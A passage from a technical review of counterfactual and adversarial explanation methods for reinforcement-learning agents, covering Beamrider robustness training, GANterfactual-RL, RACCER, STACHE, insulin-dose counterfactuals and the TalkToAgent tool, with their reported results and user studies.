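Therefore, when an explanation alters the screen, the change affects the action through a tree of predictions. Even a small change alters the first latent state, from which every imagined future starts.

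### Adapting the penalty

In 2019, Woods and colleagues used a training penalty on the gradient of a randomly chosen class's score, but the Beamrider agent has no classes. It outputs Q values and policy scores, which become action probabilities, for the present screen and for each step of a rollout (a sequence of imagined steps). Woods, Grushin and colleagues therefore penalised the gradient of one randomly chosen policy or Q output at a random rollout depth.

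Choosing the depth at random extends the penalty to predictions about later steps. If the penalty covered only the outputs for the present screen, a faint speckle could leave those outputs unchanged and still make the agent predict a collision three steps after moving left. The search would then avoid moving left for no visible reason. Penalising every output at every depth would also prevent this, but an agent with nine actions, two outputs for each action, and depths from 0 to 5 would need 108 gradient calculations per training screen.

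Policy scores and Q values also have different scales. Suppose moving one enemy changes a policy score by 1 and a Q value by 100, simply because Q values are measured in points. The penalty usually squares each gradient, so it would be 10,000 times as large for the Q value. Training would mostly reduce the Q-value gradients and barely change the policy. The speedometer caused the same problem in the braking example, but with inputs instead of outputs. The researchers added a correction for this difference in scale.

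They also had to change how training sets the strength of the penalty, ψ. In 2019, Woods and colleagues had an automatic method for this, which aimed at a chosen training loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). With their typical settings, it was

ψ = 220 × exp(0.02 × Σ c)

For each batch of pictures with loss L, c is −ln(L/L_target), limited to the range from −0.01 to 1. The sum can't fall below zero, so ψ never drops below 220. ψ rises by about 2 per cent after a batch with a loss far below the target and falls by at most 0.02 per cent after one with a loss above it. The network thus becomes as robust as it can while still reaching the target.

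That works for labelled pictures, because the labels stay the same during training. A MuZero-style agent produces its own targets, the action probabilities from its search and the returns from its games, and both change as it improves. When the agent first reaches a new sector, unfamiliar enemies can raise the loss, and the 2019 method would respond by relaxing the penalty. If the agent settles into an easy routine, the loss falls, and the penalty would grow until the agent had difficulty learning anything new.

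The Beamrider version uses a fixed gradient size as its target instead. That target means roughly the same thing at every stage of training, because the gradient determines how large a perturbation has to be, whatever the loss.

A single figure for gradient size can obscure large differences between pixels. In the standard ImageNet network that Woods and colleagues measured in 2019, the largest gradient in each picture averaged 3.9, about 76 times the overall average. Some pixels should also have far more influence than others in a game where a shot covers only a few pixels. The average doesn't show whether the influential pixels belong to a shot or to the background.

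The researchers also limited the size of the optimiser's adjustments to the network's weights. A classifier can recover from an oversized adjustment because it keeps seeing the same pictures, but an agent that gets worse at the game then trains on the worse games it plays. Guei and colleagues limited their decoder's gradients for a similar reason. Occasional spikes in the decoder's loss had seriously affected both the redrawn screens and the play.

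The last modification encouraged sparse changes, so that an explanation alters few parts of the screen, perhaps by adding one enemy or removing one shot. This gives an operator fewer changes to check, but as the single-pixel attacks show, a sparse explanation may still not make sense.

### Screens that the agent treats as the same

An adversarial explanation shows a change that would alter the agent's behaviour. An operator may also want to know which differences do not affect it. Woods, Grushin and colleagues introduced strategically similar autoencoders (SSAs) for this purpose.

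An ordinary autoencoder has two networks. The first compresses an input into a short list of numbers, the second rebuilds the input from that list, and training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. An SSA works in the opposite order, turning a latent state into an input and then back into a latent state. The two latent states have to match, but the screen generated between them can differ from the one the agent received.

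Suppose the braking car's latent state is its braking score, 0.5v − 0.4d. At 20 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, the score is −2. An SSA could turn −2 into 24 m/s and 35 metres, because 12 − 14 is also −2. The round trip preserves the score exactly, even though both readings have changed. Comparing the two pairs of readings shows an operator that the car treats these situations as equivalent and coasts in both. If the operator thinks the second one calls for braking, the policy has a fault that a search for the smallest change that flips the decision wouldn't have revealed.

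The decoder that Guei and colleagues built can't show whether the latent state records an object, because they trained it to reproduce the real screen. When it left out the ball in Breakout, the latent state might have contained no record of the ball, or the decoder might have failed to draw something so small. An SSA is easier to interpret. If a screen without the ball produces exactly the same latent state as the real screen, the agent can't be using the ball in that situation, because it computes everything afterwards from the latent state.

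In practice the match will be close but not exact, and a small difference in the latent state could still affect the agent's choice of action. An object that does appear in the redrawn screen may also be irrelevant to the agent, because an SSA can draw details that make no difference.

SSAs also depend on the agent being robust. In a fragile network, a screen full of static can produce the same latent state as a real one, and an SSA that found such a screen would have succeeded without telling the operator anything useful. Guei and colleagues found that their decoder did worst on screens from early in training, which the finished agent no longer encountered. If SSAs have the same weakness, they will be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, when an operator is most likely to want an explanation.

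### The decision tool and its two surprises

Woods, Grushin and colleagues propose an intelligent decision tool that combines these parts for someone who shares decisions with the agent. It displays the probability that the agent gives to each action and a safety margin. The margin is the number of random actions that can be tolerated, with high confidence, before the expected loss exceeds a chosen limit. It comes from the group's work on criticality, which a later section explains. The altered screens show what would have to differ for the agent to recommend another action.

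The probabilities and the margin measure different things. Suppose the agent gives "left" 40 per cent and "right" 38 per cent. On an empty screen, either move is fine, the margin is large, and there is no reason to interrupt the operator. If two enemies are closing in and only one side is safe, the same percentages come with a small margin, and the operator should look at once. The agent might also give "left" 95 per cent when the margin is small. A tool that called for help only when the agent was undecided would miss this case, even though a confident mistake would be just as harmful.

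The altered screens help the operator check the agent's recommendation. If the agent recommends "left", and the screen altered to make it choose "right" lacks an enemy on the right, the agent is probably avoiding that enemy. The operator can then see whether the enemy is really there and whether it matters. If the altered screen differs only in the background, the operator has less reason to trust the recommendation.

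The researchers demonstrated the tool on four situations from Beamrider. The explanations showed that, surprisingly, the agent relied partly on the positions of the gridlines and the displayed sector number.

Both have innocent explanations. The gridlines move regularly, so the agent could use their positions to time a shot or a dodge. The sector number indicates what kind of enemies to expect, and a good human player might use it the same way. But an agent can also use such cues as shortcuts. If one move happened to work well in sector 3 during training, the agent might learn to make it whenever the number 3 is on the screen, whatever the enemies are doing.

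The altered screens can't distinguish between these possibilities, just as the altered cat photograph couldn't isolate the effect of the face. To distinguish between them, someone could change only the sector number, then measure how much the action probabilities change and whether the agent's score drops.

The surprises are still the best evidence for the method in the Beamrider work. People watching the agent dodge and shoot would have little reason to suspect that it was using the sector number. These findings are more useful to a developer than to an operator in the middle of a game. A developer can hide the number during training and see whether the agent plays as well without it, but an operator who learns that slightly lower gridlines would have led to a different move has no obvious way to use that.

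The same finding points to a security weakness, because an attacker who can overwrite one corner of the screen might be able to influence the agent without altering any enemies on it.

### Nearly twice the perturbation

Woods, Grushin and colleagues compared the agent trained with their method to one trained without it. Changing the robust agent's policy by a given amount required a perturbation with 1.81 times the RMSE. The two agents played about equally well, scoring 9,135 and 9,274, a difference of 1.5 per cent.

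Although this trade-off looks much better than the one for image classifiers, the gain in robustness is smaller than the threefold rise in accuracy-robustness area (ARA) that even the lightest penalty gave the CIFAR-10 classifier, also without reducing its accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two measures differ, but it suggests that the Beamrider agent may be in the range where some robustness can be gained with almost no loss in performance, and that a stronger penalty might have lowered its score more.

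The ratio also doesn't show whether an attack would be visible. If an ordinary agent chooses a different action when every pixel shifts by one step on a 256-step grey scale, an agent 1.81 times as robust does so at less than two steps, and a person wouldn't notice either shift.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper that introduced MuZero, gives Beamrider scores of about 364 for random play, 16,927 for a human player and 454,994 for MuZero. Both of the agents that Woods, Grushin and colleagues compared scored a little over halfway between random play and the human player, which is about 2 per cent of MuZero's score.

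Part of the gap probably comes from the amount of training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) compares several methods after 200 million steps in the game. MuZero scored 201,154, and PPO, a common method that doesn't plan with a learned model, scored 7,973. Test conditions may differ between these papers, but not by enough to make 9,000 points a strong result for an agent of this type.

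A weak baseline makes it harder to judge how much robustness reduces performance. A penalty on sensitivity could make an agent less responsive to details of a few pixels. An agent that scores 450,000 points may need those details, but one that scores 9,000 may depend mostly on large, obvious features such as the nearest enemy, which the penalty would not affect. The paper has no results from stronger agents, so its finding that robustness barely reduced performance is established only for play at the 9,000-point level.

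The robustness measure is also limited because a change in the policy doesn't always hurt the agent. Swapping "left" for "right" on an empty screen does no harm, while a much smaller change at the wrong moment can lose the agent a life. The researchers didn't report an ARA, which would have covered every attack size instead of one chosen change in the policy. The original ARA needs a correct label for each picture, which a game doesn't have, but the agent's score could replace accuracy, and random play could replace the naive guess. The curve would then show how many points an attacker could take away at each attack size. Attacks designed to lower the score over many steps would be an even harder test, and the section on tampered observations and actions covers them.

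The paper argues that altered screens help a user make the correct decision, but no users made decisions with them, so the decision tool also lacks a user trial. Nobody knows whether operators would understand the altered screens, make better choices with them, or have time to study them. All the public results also come from Beamrider, an odd choice for testing shared control because the game demands an action several times a second, which leaves no time to consult anybody.

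### A later test with people

As of October 2026, the Beamrider work seems to have had no independent replication or direct follow-up. The closest later study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), uses a different method but includes the human trial that the Beamrider work lacked. It builds on DreamerV3, another agent that learns a model of its world. An ordinary world model predicts what follows from a state and an action. The study adds a reverse world model, which takes an action and the resulting state and predicts the previous state. When a user wishes the agent had taken a different action, the reverse model generates the situation in which the agent would have been expected to take it.

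The reverse model is a second copy of the world model, trained on the same experience in reversed order with the rewards removed. This method needs neither a search for the smallest change nor a penalty on gradients. But the resulting picture is a prediction of what usually comes before a given move, and the agent might act differently if it were really in that state. An adversarial explanation avoids this problem because anyone can test it on the agent itself.

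For the trial, Singh and colleagues recruited 70 people online and showed them videos of an agent trying to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional world with unusual ingredients, such as lava. In each of four scenarios, someone had tampered with the kitchen, and the agent failed or wasted time. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. All of them saw the video and four snapshots. Next to each snapshot, 37 randomly chosen participants also saw a picture of what the agent had expected.

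| What had changed | Correct with the pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| An essential object had moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| An essential object was missing | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The differences are large for a study of this size, and Singh and colleagues found them statistically significant in every scenario. People with the pictures also reported less mental effort and took about as long as the others, roughly three and a half minutes per scenario. That would be far too slow during a game of Beamrider, but it may be acceptable for investigating a failure afterwards.

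The design made the task unusually well suited to these explanations. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in a single, unchanging kitchen so that any alteration would confuse it. The reverse model learned from the same kitchen, so its pictures showed roughly what the kitchen had looked like before the tampering, and participants could find the answer by comparing two images. An agent trained in many kitchens would have no single expected layout, and its explanations might be much harder to use. The other group got nothing in place of the pictures, so the trial doesn't show whether these explanations work better than a heatmap or a sentence of text.

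Participants who saw the pictures also reported more trust in the system. Singh and colleagues had predicted this and count it as a success. But the agent had gone wrong in all four scenarios, and an operator who understands why a controller keeps failing might reasonably trust it less.

The trial supports part of the case for the Beamrider tool because it shows that people without technical training can use a picture of an alternative situation to diagnose an agent's mistake. But the participants never had to choose an action for the agent or decide whether to overrule it, which is what the Beamrider tool is for. Singh and colleagues suggest that users who understand an agent could steer it by changing its surroundings, but they didn't test this.

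Counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning have been slow to reach more realistic tasks. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes these methods as few and applied so far only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. This leaves out some work, including that of Samadi and colleagues on simulated highways and roundabouts, but those settings are also simplified.

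## Counterfactuals for Pac-Man, glucose control and Lunar Lander

Adversarial explanations come from an attack on the controller's own network, and people can read them only if that network has been trained to be robust. Other methods leave the controller unchanged and restrict the search for alternatives. Some generate the altered screen with a second network that has learned what the game looks like. Others try out actions in a simulator, so every alternative is a situation the controller could reach. Still other methods start from the same situation and look for actions that would have led to a better outcome.

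### Screens drawn by a second network

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) wanted a tool for people who have to decide whether a controller is fit for use. The user would watch a replay, stop at a key moment, and ask for a screen on which the agent would have acted differently. In one example from Space Invaders, a game in which the player's ship exchanges fire with approaching enemies, the agent moves left and shoots. With one enemy removed, it moves right instead.

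Their method uses a generator, a network that draws whole screens, trained on 25 million steps of the agent's play. They also tried an existing method that alters pixels directly, as a possible baseline for their tests with people. They did not use it because, even after a long search for good settings, its screens were either identical to the originals or covered in visual noise.

An encoder compresses each screen into 16 numbers, and the generator redraws the screen from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. If the two are trained only to redraw the screen accurately, the generator can ignore the probabilities, because the 16 numbers contain all it needs. Olson and colleagues therefore added a discriminator, a network trained to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers, and trained the encoder to make those predictions fail. The numbers then describe only what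 doesn't affect the agent's choice. The generator has to get everything else from the probabilities, so changing the probabilities changes the screen.

Simply setting the wanted action to 100 per cent could give unrealistic screens, since the agent rarely produces such probabilities. The method instead searches for suitable ones in a compressed copy of the agent's latent state, by minimising

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′))

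Here z₀ is the compressed state for the real screen, z is the altered one, and π(z, a′) is the probability the agent assigns to the wanted action a′ at z. The first term keeps the change small, and the second rewards a higher probability of a′. Wachter's search makes the same trade-off, but this one measures distance between the agent's internal states rather than between pixels.

Small objects could disappear, as the ball in Breakout did with the MuZero decoder. Most of a screen is background, so tiny improvements there can outweigh a missing bullet in the training loss. Olson and colleagues made training ignore any pixel already within about two brightness steps of its correct value, which kept the bullets on the screen.

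Nothing in this procedure checks that the agent would choose the wanted action if it received the finished picture. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, ran that check and proposed a method that did better. They treat the problem like turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. All the screens on which the agent moves left form one set, all those on which it moves right form another, and a generator learns to translate between the sets. During training:

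- a discriminator tries to tell the generator's screens from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic screens;
- the discriminator also guesses which action each screen would lead to, and the generator has to make it guess the wanted one;
- translating a screen to another action and back has to restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

| Agent | Altered screens that produced the wanted action, Huber and colleagues | The same, Olson and colleagues |
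|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, normal reward | 59% | 28% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for survival | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% |
| Space Invaders, blind to its own ship | 53% | 17% |

The Pac-Man agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents have six, so a picture that triggered an action at random would succeed 20 or 17 per cent of the time. The older method's success rate is about the same as this in four of the five rows.

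The newer method still fails in 30 to 54 per cent of cases, probably in part because its generator learns from the discriminator's predictions about the agent rather than from the agent itself. This lets the method explain any controller from a record of screens and actions, but the discriminator's errors carry over into the generated screens. The check may also be too strict. The agents take four successive screens as input, but both methods generate only one, so Huber and colleagues repeated each altered screen four times. The resulting input contains no motion, which is a problem for an agent that relies on movement.

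Anyone with access to the agent could run the same check and discard the pictures that fail. A picture that passes is not necessarily a good explanation, because, as Olson and colleagues point out, an imperceptible adversarial change can also give the desired action a high probability. They concluded that only people could judge the pictures.

### What people learned from the pictures

In the first of two studies by Olson and colleagues, 30 people without machine-learning expertise played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 images on a scale from "completely fake" to "completely real". Ten images came from the game, ten from the full method and ten from a cut-down version of it. The researchers concluded that the screens their method generated were realistic enough to be useful.

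In the second study, people had to work out which of two agents was flawed. The researchers needed several attempts to design a suitable flaw. When they hid half the screen, the agent played only in the visible half, which anyone could notice. Hiding the barriers had no effect, because the agent learned where they were. An agent that couldn't see the bullets spent most of the game under the barriers, and one that couldn't see the enemies never learned to play well. Finally, they hid the player's ship. The resulting agent needed 160 million training steps, compared with 50 million for the normal one, but the two scored almost the same, and people couldn't tell them apart by watching.

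For comparison, some participants saw real screens instead of generated ones. Each was the closest match to the original, among 25 million recorded steps, on which the agent had taken the other action. Even with that many steps, the closest match sometimes looked quite different from the original. Participants identified the flawed agent more effectively with generated screens than with real ones or no explanation.

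The pictures rarely change the agent's action, yet they can still help people understand the agent, and Huber and colleagues offer a convincing reason. An agent that can't see its ship doesn't use the ship's position, so the generator leaves the ship where it is while other objects change. A person who notices this can infer that the agent ignores the ship, even if the altered screen wouldn't have led to another action. The result therefore supports using the pictures to find objects that an agent neglects, but it is much weaker evidence that they explain particular decisions.

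Huber and colleagues set a harder task. They trained three Pac-Man agents. One was rewarded with the normal game score, which gives the most points for eating blue ghosts, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one got a small reward for every step it survived. Participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw five typical situations for each agent and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to it. They scored a point for an agent if they chose its main object and no wrong one. One group saw only the situations, and the other two groups each also saw altered screens from one of the two methods.

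The group without explanations averaged 0.8 points out of 3, the group with the older method's pictures averaged 1.18, and the group with the newer method's pictures averaged 1.65. The last group's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. Huber and colleagues had expected the older method to mislead people and tested only for that, so they did not properly test the older method's smaller gain.

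Uneven exclusions may have affected the result. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and excluded those who never looked at the explanations, gave nonsensical answers or rushed. They excluded nobody from the group without explanations, two from the older method's group and seven from the newer method's, so the people left in that last group may simply have been more careful.

Knowing an agent's goals did not help people choose between agents. All three groups did about equally well when asked which of two agents they should pick to score more points or to survive longer. Choosing correctly also depends on knowing Pac-Man. The agent trained to survive lasted about 6,490 steps and averaged 944 points, while the one trained on the normal score lasted 708 steps and averaged 2,036. Yet people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

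Participants who saw no explanations rated their satisfaction at 3.77 on a five-point scale, significantly higher than the 3.20 from those who saw the older method's pictures. The newer pictures did not raise satisfaction either. Participants who saw either method's pictures complained of visual flaws, and Huber and colleagues suspect that the pictures also took extra effort to interpret.

### Situations the controller can reach

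A realistic screen may show a situation that could never follow from the present one. The braking car has only two actions, so at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 metres it can't get to 22.4 m/s and 28 metres, the nearest point at which it would brake. But if the car in front is doing 18 m/s, the gap shrinks by 2 metres every second. After 2.5 seconds of coasting, the gap is 25 metres and the car is on the verge of braking (ignoring the little speed it loses on the way). That point is 5 units away on the chart instead of 3.12, but the car will reach it just by coasting.

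Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, make this objection to both of the image methods. They argue that two states can look alike and still be many actions apart, and that chance events may spoil an alternative before the controller arrives. Advice that is hard to follow, or doesn't deliver what it promised, wastes people's time and costs the system their trust. Their method searches for a sequence of actions A that leads from the present state x to a state in which the controller would choose the wanted action a′. It scores each sequence on three measures, all of which should be low:

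- Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would take those actions, with probabilities computed from its Q values.
- Stochastic uncertainty is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses a′ on arrival. The method estimates this by simulating the sequence ten times.

The total to minimise is a weighted sum:

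L = αR + βF + γS

Suppose a sequence has two actions, where the maximum is 20. The agent would take the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.5, and nine of ten simulations end with the wanted action. Then R is 0.1, F is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and S is 0.1, so with equal weights of 1 the total is 0.8. Most of the total comes from the fidelity term F. This term also penalises length, because each additional action multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

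Fidelity is meant to ensure that the explanation reflects how the agent being explained actually behaves. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of an agent that needs either a red or a blue key to open a door. If the agent always goes for the blue key, it is misleading to explain that it would have gone to the door with the red one.

The search builds a tree of possible futures, dividing its trials between promising and neglected actions by a rule much like the one MuZero-style agents use. In each of 300 rounds, it picks a state in the tree, tries every action there and scores the results. When an action has several possible outcomes, it samples from them. At the end, it keeps only the states in which the agent would choose a′ and returns the one with the lowest total.

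In the main test, the agent had to shoot a dragon on a grid of 5 by 5 squares. Trees and walls stood in the way, which it could chop down but which could grow back or reappear. All of RACCER's alternatives were realistic and produced the wanted action. With the image method of Huber and colleagues, adapted to the grid, 76 per cent were realistic and 58 per cent produced the wanted action. But RACCER could hardly have scored lower, because it finds its states by playing the game and discards those that fail. The comparison on the three new measures also favours RACCER, because it minimises them and because any state from the other method that didn't appear in a tree of possible futures automatically got the worst score.

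As a result, RACCER covered fewer cases, finding no alternative in 123 of 500. In 80 of these, the trained agent would never have chosen the desired action, so there was no alternative to find. The remaining 43 were real failures, 8.6 per cent of the total. On a second task, crossing a frozen lake, RACCER had 5 real failures out of 400.

Gajcin and Dusparic also generated explanations for agents that had received only a tenth of the training, which matters because developers most need explanations while an agent is still making mistakes. The share of frozen-lake cases in which RACCER found any alternative fell from 81 to 44 per cent, although they report that it did about as well as before. The image method still produced an alternative every time, but on the frozen lake only 20 per cent of its alternatives led to the wanted action.

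Their user study compared the two methods' explanations on the dragon game, with 63 people in the RACCER group and 58 in the image-method group after attention checks. For each agent, participants studied ten situations with two alternatives each, then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations. The RACCER group was right 76.2 per cent of the time and the other group 70.9 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference. No group went without explanations, so the study can't show how much either method helped.

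As with Pac-Man, the group that made better predictions was no better at choosing an agent. One agent walked round walls to save effort and the other chopped through them to save time. Participants had to say which they would use to keep costs down and which to finish quickly. The RACCER group chose correctly 53 per cent of the time and the other group 59 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and guessing would have given 50 per cent. Participants found RACCER's explanations more useful, detailed and complete, but not significantly more actionable, even though RACCER requires reachable states so that its advice will be practical.

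### Moving bikes around a city

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, which appeared in August 2026, Gajcin, Dusparic and their colleague Juan Rosero measured how long the search takes. They trained a controller to move bikes between five stations in a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. The controller took in 38 numbers, such as bike counts, the weather and the type of day, and its reward fell by 100 for each missing bike and by 0.01 for each bike it moved. The researchers chose 100 moments at which the best and worst actions differed greatly in value and used each method to look for any situation that would have changed the controller's decision.

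The tests covered the original RACCER and two variants that replace its tree with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and modifies the best sequences in each generation. "Advance" looks ahead from the present state. "Rewind" goes back several steps and looks for different past actions that would have led to another decision now, which suits an investigation after the event.

| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible | Inputs changed |
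|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 0.001 s | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 s | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 s | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 s | 100% | 59% |

GANterfactual-RL also needed more than half a day of training before it could produce anything. All four methods found an alternative in 99 per cent of cases. A result counted as "plausible" if it broke none of three rules, one of which is that a station can't hold more bikes than it has room for. GANterfactual-RL's generator broke a rule in almost a fifth of cases because it had learned what states look like but not how one quantity limits another.

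Three minutes is fast enough for someone planning tomorrow's bike movements but too slow to help a driver. The number of changes, shown in the last column, may be a worse problem. Even the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 inputs, and a person would have to work out which of them mattered. The method that altered the Beamrider screens encouraged sparse changes, but that is harder to do in RACCER because many things change at once in a running system. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't test the explanations on people.

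They also had to modify the simulation so that it could restart from any intermediate state. An operator can't restart a real bike network this way, so they would need a simulator accurate enough to use instead.

### When an unreachable state is worth knowing

In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) deliberately ignore reachability. They describe a state by factors, such as a taxi's row and column and the passenger's location, and measure the distance between two states by adding up the differences in each factor. Moving the taxi by one square counts as 1, and so does changing the passenger's location to any other. A search then spreads outwards from the current state, one unit at a time, and checks which action the controller would choose in each state it reaches.

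The search finds the robustness region, which is the connected set of states around the current one in which the action stays the same, and the minimal counterfactuals, which are the closest states in which it changes. Because the search is exact, no closer state changes the action, a guarantee that gradient searches for images can't give. The exact search also doesn't need access to the network's weights.

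Elashkin and Grumberg applied the method to Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. In one situation, the taxi is already at the passenger's location. An untrained agent drove north into a wall, and its region contained nine states with no obvious connection. A fully trained agent picked up the passenger, and its region shrank to three states that differed only in the destination. This makes sense because the destination is irrelevant to a pickup, while moving either the taxi or the passenger would make a pickup impossible.

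The pattern was reversed when the taxi was on its way to a passenger. The half-trained agent drove the wrong way, and any change to the state altered its choice. The fully trained agent drove south throughout a region of 125 states. The size of a region is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the action should be sensitive to changes in the state. A region can also be large when the action is wrong, as it was for the untrained taxi.

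The method helps with debugging because the two results show what a decision depends on and what it doesn't. In a small navigation game, Elashkin and Grumberg found a spot where the agent moved forward but almost any change of position or direction made it turn, which its average score would not have revealed.

The results depend on how the user divides up the state, which is the same problem of units as in the braking example. Somebody has to decide that moving one square counts as much as changing the passenger's location. Exact search also becomes slow when a region is large. A shortened version stops once it has found all the nearest flips, but even that would be infeasible on the raw pixels of an Atari screen.

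Counterfactual states need to be reachable if the explanation is meant as advice, because a user can't act on a state that the system can't get to. Someone studying the effects of false sensor readings needs the unreachable states, because an attacker can overwrite a reading without bringing about the situation it describes. For example, the braking car can't accelerate to 22.4 m/s, but an attacker could still make its speedometer show that speed.

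### Better insulin doses and landings

All the methods so far keep the controller's behaviour fixed and vary the situation. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) instead take a recorded sequence of actions and look for a similar one that would have earned more reward from the same starting state. In their main example, a controller sets a diabetic patient's insulin dose every three minutes, and a doctor might ask which slightly different doses would have kept blood glucose in a better range.

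A dose is continuous, so there are no separate actions to list and try. Dong and colleagues measure the distance between the recorded actions a and the alternatives a′ as

D = Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ)

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each change counts in proportion to the original dose, so reducing 0.05 units to 0.04 adds about 0.2. The measure behaves strangely when the original dose is zero. If δ is 0.001, giving 0.01 units where the patient received none adds 10, about 50 times as much as the same change to a dose of 0.05. The search would then be very reluctant to suggest insulin at a moment when the controller had given none, even if that was its mistake.

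The exact problem is to minimise D while earning more reward than the recorded sequence. Dong and colleagues solve an easier one, which is to maximise

G − λD

where G is the total reward over the sequence and λ sets the price of departing from the original. The two can have different answers. Suppose that λ is 1, one alternative gains 0.1 at a distance of 0.05, and another gains 3 at a distance of 1. The exact problem prefers the first alternative, because it is closer and still an improvement. The easier problem prefers the second. The resulting explanations are good compromises and not the smallest changes that would have helped.

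To find these counterfactuals, Dong and colleagues train a new policy with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. TD3 trains one network to choose actions and two others to estimate their Q values, and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating them. The new policy starts from the same state as a recorded sequence and acts for the same number of steps, and they subtract λD from its final reward. After training on many sequences, the policy can generate alternatives for new sequences without a new search.

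A doctor may not allow some doses to change, so the method can keep a fixed rule in certain states, such as giving 0.03 units per step whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL. During training, the simulator applies the rule in those states until glucose has risen, then returns control to the new policy, which learns to plan around the interruptions. In one published hour of simulated treatment, the recorded doses earned a reward of 12.8, while an alternative at a distance of 1.13 earned 13.7 and also followed the rule.

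Dong and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved, and on Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a rocket has to land on a pad. Each sequence had 20 steps. The method got ten attempts per sequence, and the researchers counted how often at least one of them did better than the recorded sequence. They compared the method with running the original policy again, and repeated everything for three patients in the diabetes simulator and three strengths of gravity in Lunar Lander.

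| Lunar Lander | Better outcome found, one gravity | Better outcome found, three gravities |
|---|---|---|
| New policy, free everywhere | 81% | 82% |
| Original policy kept in some states | 65% | 54% |
| Engines off in some states | 31% | 42% |
| Original policy run again | 61% | 50% |

The fixed rule applied in states where the rocket had little sideways speed. Keeping the engines off in those states halved the success rate with one gravity, compared with rerunning the original policy. This is unsurprising, since a rocket that has stopped drifting still has to slow its fall. A constraint can be so restrictive that it leaves no better alternative. With the simulated patients, all three versions of the method did better than rerunning the original policy.

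The last row of the table also weakens the case for calling these results "counterfactual". If running the same policy again often gives a better result, a better result from the new policy doesn't show that the changed actions were responsible. A doctor who asks what would have happened with other doses is asking about the same day, with the same meals and the same response to insulin. Tsirtsis and colleagues had earlier used a causal model, which can hold such chance events fixed, but their method handled only discrete actions. Dong and colleagues don't use a causal model.

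Their second measure partly addresses this by comparing the new policy's gain in reward, relative to the amount of change, with the rerun's. For the unconstrained method, the new policy's relative gain was larger in 67 per cent of cases with one patient and 86 per cent with three. In Lunar Lander, the figure rose from 38 per cent with one gravity to 94 per cent with three. Dong and colleagues credit the more varied training, but the rerun did worse with three gravities, which made it easier to beat.

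These results come from only 18 test sequences for diabetes and 12 for Lunar Lander. No patient or doctor saw the explanations. If a different dose would have been better in a simulator, that is only a reason for a doctor to look again at the controller.

### Matching the explanation to the question

Someone with a question about a controller also has to know which of these tools to use. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to select a tool based on the question a user types, and another model to explain the resulting charts in words. The researchers tested it on a system of four connected water tanks and two pumps, with a controller that had to keep the two lower tanks at set levels.

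The system can simulate three kinds of alternative. A user can ask what would happen if pump 1 ran at 2.5 volts for a while, ask for more cautious behaviour overall, or ask for a different controller, such as one that only switches the pumps on and off. For cautious behaviour, the system moves each new action only a fraction α of the way from the previous action towards the controller's output. If a pump is at 2 volts, the controller keeps outputting 4 and α is 0.3, the pump gets 2.6 volts at the next step and 3.02 at the one after. For a different controller, a language model writes the program, and other models check and correct it.

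OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the right tool for 97.5 per cent of 90 questions when it had a few examples to follow, and the smallest model Kim and colleagues tested did so for 88.7 per cent. Kim and colleagues wrote the questions themselves, so operators with vaguer questions would probably get worse results. The researchers also judged the written explanations themselves.

One of their cases shows why a person might want to see consequences and not just altered situations. When the target level for one tank changed, its water level first moved the wrong way, which looks like a mistake. When Kim and colleagues simulated the opposite behaviour, that tank improved at once, but the other lower tank got worse and overall control suffered. The controller's original behaviour allowed a brief error in one tank but avoided a larger one elsewhere. A search for the water level at which the controller would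 have acted differently could not have revealed this trade-off.

The braking car gives a different answer to each question:

| Question | Answer for the car coasting at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it coast? | It weighs speed against the gap, and at 22.4 m/s and 28 metres it would be about to brake. | Altered screens, STACHE |
| What situation will change its action? | A gap of 25 metres, after two and a half more seconds of coasting. | RACCER |
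| Would something else have gone better? | Simulate braking now, and compare the returns. | Dong and colleagues, TalkToAgent |

Neither of the first two answers shows whether coasting was wise. This may be why people in both the Pac-Man and the dragon studies understood the agents better but couldn't choose between them. To choose the agent that will score more or finish sooner, a person has to know how each agent's decisions turn out over a whole game, but the explanations showed only when an agent would have decided differently. The participants might have done better if they had watched a simulated game from each agent side by side.

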